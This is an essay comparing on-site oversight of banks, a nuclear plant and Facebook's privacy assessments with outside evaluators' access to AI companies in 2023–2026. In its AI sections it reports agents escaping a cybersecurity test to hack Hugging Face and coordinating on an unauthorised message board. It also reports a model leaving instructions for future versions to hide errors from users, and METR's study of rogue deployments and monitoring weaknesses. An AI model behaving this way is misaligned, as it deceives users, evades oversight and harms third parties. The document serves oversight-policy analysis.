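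Even so, examiners learn much of what they know about a bank from material its managers have prepared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described examiners' methods in *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000). Examiners followed a large bank's condition mainly by reading management reports and meeting senior staff. They used their judgment to choose which operations to examine closely, and gave the others less scrutiny. This is hard to avoid when a few dozen people watch a bank with tens of thousands of employees.

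Examiners who find a weakness send the bank a private notice, usually called a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has to fix the problem. If it does not, the regulator can lower its confidential rating, negotiate a private agreement or issue a public order. Regulators keep most of this secret because news of a weakness could cause customers to withdraw their money, so depositors and shareholders can't tell whether examiners have missed a problem or have found it and spent two years disputing it with the bank.

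### David Beim's study of the New York Fed

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim to find out why its examiners had not headed off the financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor and former banker, had advised the New York Fed in 1997 to monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. This time he interviewed dozens of employees without restrictions, with the understanding that his report would stay secret. A commission on the crisis published it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

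Beim told ProPublica that officials had seen the risks building and given long presentations about them, but that no meeting had ended with a decision to act. In his report he blamed a culture in which managers sought consensus and each layer of review weakened the findings. Some employees thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting. Senior officials asked Beim to delete this remark, and he refused.

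The GAO defines regulatory capture as a regulator acting in the interest of the industry instead of the public. Beim's interviews are good evidence that employees believed this was happening. The interviews can't show how many findings managers had softened, or whether firmer findings would have prevented any of the losses.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim recommended hiring experts willing to contradict their bosses. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed's team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She became worried by what she saw and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months.

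One dispute concerned a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman emailed the examiners that it would take over some of Santander's shares in a Brazilian subsidiary and return them a few years later. The deal would reduce the capital Santander needed and earn Goldman a fee of about $40 million. It closed that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the examiners, called the deal "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have.

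The team questioned Goldman's executives about the deal anyway. Afterwards, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. The law required Goldman to answer questions, but examiners have to know that a deal exists before they can ask about it. So they had some reason to protect the bank's goodwill, even though this made them more cautious.

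Segarra's main task was to determine whether, on 1 November 2011, Goldman had the firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that Fed guidance recommended. It took her months and repeated requests to obtain the documents. Two of Goldman's six divisions had policies dated December 2011, and another division's policy was unfinished. A Goldman executive had told the examiners that there was "no one policy per se". Segarra compared this with Morgan Stanley's policy, which covered all employees and gave 20 examples of possible conflicts. She concluded that Goldman did not have a firm-wide policy.

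Silva disagreed, because Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. He suggested saying that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra would not change her finding herself, but she was willing to let senior officials overrule it after she submitted it. A committee that included senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System overruled it. She never appeared before the committee, according to ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*.

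The New York Fed "categorically" rejected Segarra's allegations. It said it had dismissed her solely for her performance, that she had never worked as an examiner before, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously. She sued, but the trial judge ruled that the whistleblower law she relied on did not apply to her case. The appeals court agreed that she had no valid claim (*Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.*, 2d Cir. 2015). Neither court decided who was right about Goldman.

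Segarra and her superiors disagreed partly because she tested Goldman against the Fed's guidance, while they asked whether it had anything that could reasonably count as a policy. The documents support her on the guidance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and parts of the recordings support that. Her managers were entitled to overrule her, but they also pressed her to change the finding before she submitted it. If she had agreed, a later reader of the file might never have learned that an examiner had reached a different conclusion.

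### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank reported many of the weaknesses they found. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Fed's inspector general put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion, according to a summary on the research site beSpacific.

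The bank had 31 unresolved findings from its examiners, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 the examiners had criticised its preparations for a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. They also began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal, non-public agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not taken "forceful enough action".

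The examiners were less well informed than the number of their findings suggests. In three successive annual examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. Meanwhile, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made the danger look smaller. The Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it correct the ones they did identify.

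The Fed was judging itself in this review, and Michael Barr, who led it, had an interest in the result. He had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, and he partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach under his predecessor. *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (Rugaber and Sweet, 2023) also lists weakened regulation among the causes the Fed gave. The inspector general carried out a separate review in September 2023, and the Fed's head of supervision staff said it reinforced Barr's findings.

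### Davis-Besse

Inspectors at American nuclear plants have closer physical access than bank examiners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The operator must give them an office and the same freedom of movement as regular employees. An embedded evaluator at an AI company should have similar access. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

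On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten through about 17 cm of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to take the load, held back the pressurised water. The workers found the cavity by chance, according to the summary *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

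Resident inspectors could not see the damage on their daily rounds, because insulation and a steel structure covered the lid, and nobody could work near it while the reactor was running. But the leak had left signs elsewhere. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers, and rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, which workers had to change much more often than usual. During a shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid, which the GAO (2004) later reproduced. The GAO concluded that inspectors knew of several signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise how important they were or pass on everything they knew.

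The NRC appointed a task force under Arthur Howell, one of its own managers, to examine its part in the failure. In its September 2002 report, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the task force found that the NRC, the operator and the industry had not followed up properly on similar problems at other plants, and that the NRC had not combined the information it already had about Davis-Besse. According to the NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded in 1993, and the NRC had agreed, that operators would notice a leaking nozzle long before the acid could do serious damage. This assumption probably contributed to the failures the task force found, because anyone who believed it had less reason to see the rust as a warning.

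The NRC did lack some information. In autumn 2001 FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, gave the NRC a misleading account of how thoroughly it had inspected the lid during earlier shutdowns. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC also failed to act firmly on what it did know. After other plants found cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December 2001 for an inspection. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February instead, and the NRC agreed. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which opposes nuclear power, criticised the agency for dropping the order. The criticism is fair, but nobody had yet discovered the cavity, so the staff thought they were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles. The delay lasted less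 than seven weeks, whereas inspectors had failed to recognise signs of corrosion for about two years.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Facebook's assessors had to check a privacy programme that the company had designed itself. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement order took effect in August 2012 and was to last 20 years. It required Facebook to have an independent professional assess the programme after six months and then every two years. Under the programme, Facebook had to identify privacy risks, design reasonable controls against them and test the controls regularly. The campaign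 group EPIC (2018) quoted these programme terms when it asked the FTC to release the assessments. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. PwC carried out four assessments in a row but did not have staff permanently at Facebook.

Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine "assertions", supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. The controls included staff training, background checks, security measures and an annual review of privacy risks. PwC tested them by questioning employees, watching them work and inspecting documents. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), PwC gave a formal conclusion on "Management's Assertion" that the programme existed and worked, which it judged against "Company-specific" criteria.

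PwC ran its own tests rather than simply taking managers at their word, but Facebook had written the claim, the criteria and the controls. PwC could therefore find that employees followed the controls without finding that the controls were good enough to protect privacy. Auditors of financial controls have a recognised outside framework for judging whether controls are adequate, but PwC apparently had nothing comparable.

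In June 2015, FTC staff asked PwC to verify in detail how far its assessment had covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. When the FTC asked again in 2017, PwC wrote that Facebook's description of the process was consistent with PwC's report. PwC had offered in 2015 to speak to the FTC directly, but these letters went through Facebook.

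### The Cambridge Analytica period

In 2014 an app built by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, as many as 87 million users in all. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in late 2015 and asked the consultancy to destroy the data. Facebook says it believed the consultancy had done so, but it did not tell the affected users until 2018, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

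| PwC's assessment period | Events | PwC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Facebook shares user data with device makers | Favourable |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Kogan's app collects data | Favourable |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | Facebook learns that Cambridge Analytica has the data | Favourable |
| February 2017 to February 2019 | Journalists expose the transfer; the FTC investigates | Critical |

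PwC's report for the third period concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy (The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018)). It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, according to the Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).

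Kogan's app could have passed a test of Facebook's procedures in 2014 because the rules themselves were weak. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) notes that Facebook then allowed apps to harvest such data. Kogan later passed on the data outside Facebook's systems, where PwC could not observe him. But by the end of 2015 people inside Facebook knew what he had done, so an assessor who asked for every known case of misuse by developers should have learned of it, if Facebook answered honestly.

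PwC had already noticed a related weakness in its first assessment, when it found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how two device makers, Microsoft and the manufacturer of the BlackBerry, used the data it shared with them. PwC still found the programme to be operating effectively, and Facebook (2013) told the FTC it was pleased with that result. The finding about device makers was blacked out in the public version of the assessment, and users learned of it only in 2018.

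### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order for Facebook, having concluded that the company did not maintain the reasonable privacy programme that the first order required. PwC's latest assessment also criticised Facebook, for instance over how it ran its privacy training (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). Facebook's programme may have got worse, but the timing suggests that PwC looked harder once the failure was public.

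The new order, which took effect in April 2020, corrected several earlier weaknesses. Assessors must gather facts and test samples themselves, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. If someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming it. The programme also covers Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter (MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*).

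The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) carried out the first assessment under the new order and found substantial gaps. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's privacy chief, Michel Protti (2021), pointed out that the order required the assessor to look for them. The public learned little about the gaps because the released version of the 230-page report was heavily redacted (MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). But the FTC cited the findings in May 2023 when it proposed stricter terms, which the company, by then called Meta, contested.

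### Does living on site help?

One argument for stationing examiners inside companies is that they learn things sooner. The examiners at Goldman heard about the Santander deal before it closed, while an annual auditor might have read about it months later. Resident examiners also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which manager avoids questions or which machine keeps breaking, and they have time to follow up on evasive answers.

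These advantages are worth less if residents become reluctant to report. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault lasts 60 days. An inspector who visits on one random day a year has about a 16% chance of being there during the fault, while a resident is certain to be there. If the visitor recognises 90% of faults, reports all of these and gets 90% of them corrected, the chance that the visit leads to a correction is about 13%. If the resident recognises 80%, reports half of these and gets half of the reported ones corrected, the chance is 20%. The resident is about six times as likely to be present during the fault, but only about 1.5 times as likely to get it corrected.

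Beim thought some deference came from a natural wish to get along with people seen every day. The American monitors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk probably felt less of this pressure, because they measured vehicles against fixed dimensions and worked for a rival government. A bank examiner makes more debatable judgments and may later want a job at the bank. People with close ties to the inspected company can also leak information to it. In 2014 the New York Fed told law enforcement that a Goldman employee might have obtained confidential supervisory information. A former Goldman employee later admitted illegally getting documents from a friend at the New York Fed, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

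To limit capture, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have policies to rotate the people in charge of supervising large banks every five years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, had no such rule for its case managers. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the bank's business from scratch. The OCC also planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices, but a new head of the agency dropped the plan in late 2017.

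Another safeguard is to keep a record of disagreements. The OCC resisted keeping early drafts of examiners' findings, arguing that they might not reflect fully informed conclusions (American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*). Drafts can be wrong, but without them a reviewer can't tell whether a manager corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient finding. In a later review, the GAO found that the OCC's procedures included documenting differences of opinion between examiners and their supervisors. Such a record would have preserved Segarra's objection whatever her superiors decided.

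## Outside access to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Banks and nuclear plants have had outside examiners on their premises for decades, but until 2026 AI companies mostly limited outsiders to testing a model shortly before its release. In early 2023, for example, the group that later became the non-profit METR tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers could not retrain the model and did not have the final version.

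### Tests of finished models

In November 2025, OpenAI still described outside assessments as tests of its models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, which let METR send requests to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the account, but readers don't know whether OpenAI blocked or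 changed any of it.

Tests of a finished model can also miss what happened during its training. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol too. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training the same model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. The two findings are compatible, since Apollo's was only a comparison with other models, but an outsider without the training records would probably not have found those instructions.

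Training records can also show whether a good test result is meaningful. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, argues that when a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, outsiders need the training data and logs to find out whether the company trained it to pass that test (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

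Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code does not define "appropriate" in practical terms, but says it may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match these phrases. The levels describe what an evaluator can see and do not measure how much assurance the result gives.

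| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Misuse of a version without safeguards |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | An evaluator could work out the model's size and design |
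| AL3, "more innovative" | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | Tampering, theft of the model, or leaks of ways round its safeguards |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with AL2 can read the probability of each next word, and so can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for the model to produce it. This works only for wording the evaluator already has in mind, so it doesn't replace open-ended testing.

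At AL3, evaluators can also look at the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. They should therefore miss fewer dangerous abilities, but they also learn things an attacker would want to know, such as which kinds of retraining defeat the safeguards.

Sharing information about the model carries separate risks. Evaluators use a company's internal test results and details of its safeguards to find blind spots, but a competitor could use the same files to copy the company's training methods, and an attacker could use them to study its defences. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass general know-how from one to another.

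Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person to the files they need, log what they open, and escort them on site. An API can let evaluators study some of a model's internals without letting them copy the model. These measures take staff time, and company staff may have no experience with them.

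Evaluators need time as well as access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators have had more than 20 working days in some other cases, which gives them time to design tests for the particular model and repeat those that go wrong.

The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards, so an evaluator's security matters as much as its honesty.

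### METR's pilot with four companies

Early in 2026 METR tried assessing companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March.

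Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's AI was progressing. METR could test the models itself, but it relied largely on the companies for information about their internal practices. Anthropic was a partial exception, because one of its employees had separately arranged for METR to test the company's defences from the inside.

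METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not ones highly robust against efforts to stop them.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was a clear improvement on the terms of many model tests. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments.

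Companies could also influence what the public learned by leaving the pilot. METR would not disclose a departure if the company had not yet approved the release of its information. If six companies joined such an exercise and two left after reading critical private reports, the public report would name only four and make the industry look better than it had looked to the evaluators. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the list of participants.

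Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR committed to mentioning a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It reported that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions. This statement is useful because METR had seen the redacted passages, but readers still have to trust its judgment about what mattered. METR acknowledged that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details.

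METR needs good working relationships with the companies, and it admitted that this had affected both the rules of the pilot and its decisions during it. It rarely objected to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Leaving out a weak claim is reasonable, but METR had access only because the companies consented, and even the examiners at Goldman Sachs, who had a legal right to the bank's information, worried about losing its goodwill.

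### Two investigations inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI let three outsiders from AI safety non-profits examine the incident. Two were from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research.

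METR (2026) reported on 26 August that the three worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first offered only two days, then invited them back twice. The three therefore did at most 18 person-days of work on site.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of it against the original records. METR said in its statement on redactions that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

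In a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents and found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

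The terms for publication were tighter than in METR's earlier pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected future evaluations to be more open. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

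### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended (Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised similar access.

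Six days later Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing safeguards and "red-teaming" models (deliberately trying to make them misbehave) among their tasks. The evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

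Anthropic pays Accenture directly for inspecting it. Separately from that fee, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. In the long run, Anthropic wants funding for inspections to come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR, which would use its own funds.

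Accenture has other reasons to want Anthropic to do well. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use its Claude models. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product based on Claude. It also expected its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. American law has restricted auditors from doing this kind of side business since the Enron scandal.

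Part of Anthropic's answer is to use several evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that the company planned to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements. That could help if the other evaluators have no similar ties and get the same access. Anthropic promised further details once the work began. TecnoAndroid judged that by mid-November OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice.

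The pledges soon gained some government backing. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI later cited it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A company could meet such a commitment while giving an outside auditor much less access than an employee has.

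### The evaluators' five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the 2024 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who run or work for evaluation groups. The signatories wanted evaluators to examine serious incidents and company practices as well as models, and set five conditions.

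The evaluators must be independent of the company. A leading AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail this condition because of its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic's payment for the evaluation would not by itself be a breach.

Companies should also admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. At the New York Fed, Carmen Segarra's dissent became public largely because she had secretly recorded her colleagues.

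The third condition is openness about methods, findings and the terms of access. Evaluators should be able to go directly to the company's board. Companies could remove information only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time.

Evaluators would also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. This would ease the pressure METR described in its pilot, but someone other than the company would have to guarantee the money.

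The remaining condition is that evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can speak to relevant staff in private. The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. This standard is more exact than "employee-like" access, which doesn't specify the kind of employee.

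### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research group that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The announcement came just after the state of California sued OpenAI over safety failures.

The table lists the agreements alongside the open letter and Anthropic's plans. Its main sources are thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length, and the reports by UA.News and Mother Jones.

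| Arrangement | Duration | Materials | Staff interviews | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Not specified | Same as senior staff doing comparable work, except customer data | Private conversations with relevant staff | Evaluator has editorial control; limited grounds and time for redaction |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Investment over five years; length of assessments not announced | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Direct conversations with employees | Terms not settled in September |
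| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months, with six researchers | Selected models, including versions saved during training; relevant code, data and monitoring records | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Not announced | Saved models, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Not specified | Publication after OpenAI removes confidential information |
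| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; perhaps eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not announced | The insides of models during training | Not specified | Goodfire will publish lessons as the work goes on |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is particularly hard to establish because a single overlooked attempt would make it false. Apollo will also see only the models and periods that the two sides have agreed on, so a finding of no attempts would not cover the company's other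 models or periods.

METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well. This should let it look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But in October METR had proposed a broad survey of bad behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was narrower. They had also agreed in principle on a wider review of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

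Transluce's work is closer to an auditor's test of whether a control is well designed. Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's model tests are and what they leave out. If the assessment planned for early 2027 goes ahead, Transluce will also receive information on how the results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This may be valuable, but as the blogger observes, it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but an assessor that could sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

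### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI says the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. They can also ask OpenAI to confirm in a formal statement what they have learned informally.

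Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that the assessors' access is very narrow. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to have real permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would make it hard for an employee to complain to Apollo about a manager in confidence. Tips, many of them from employees, expose far more corporate fraud than external auditors do, so this restriction could deprive Apollo of some of its best leads.

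Apollo's publication rules also limit how it can use interviews. If an approved employee says that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, such as from the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the employee said. Seeking evidence beyond one person's memory is sensible, but an auditor would usually try to get it from someone other than the company's management.

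Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams. States can reject individual nuclear inspectors too, so such approval does not by itself make the assessments worthless. It would be a problem if OpenAI rejected people for criticising it.

Judging by the published terms, Altman has not kept his promise so far. Ordinary employees can't see everything either, but they normally stay longer than six weeks and can speak to colleagues without permission. The blogger's more important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a task Amodei had put at the centre of his proposal. The blogger still welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and picked credible partners. Apollo believes that a truly independent assessment needs an employee's access,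 and describes its pilot as an ambitious first step.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. The blogger writes that OpenAI apparently dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the company was right.

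All three have since criticised the new agreements. Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised it publicly, and nobody had a good answer.

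The two former employees' description of the limits fits the published terms, and each had seen the negotiations or worked with evaluators. They may be bitter about losing their jobs, and their criticism doesn't settle whether the dismissals were fair. A company that admits outsiders has to be able to punish people who leak its secrets, and this one may have had good grounds for the dismissals.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could affect future assessments. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less, especially if they know colleagues lost their jobs over a similar collaboration. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may discuss.

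### Trade secrets

Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because a useful training method may be simple enough to remember, and the same evaluators often work for competitors. METR has assessed four companies, and Accenture plans to work with other AI developers. Anthropic expects leading companies to eventually use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That would increase the number of people who know each company's secrets.

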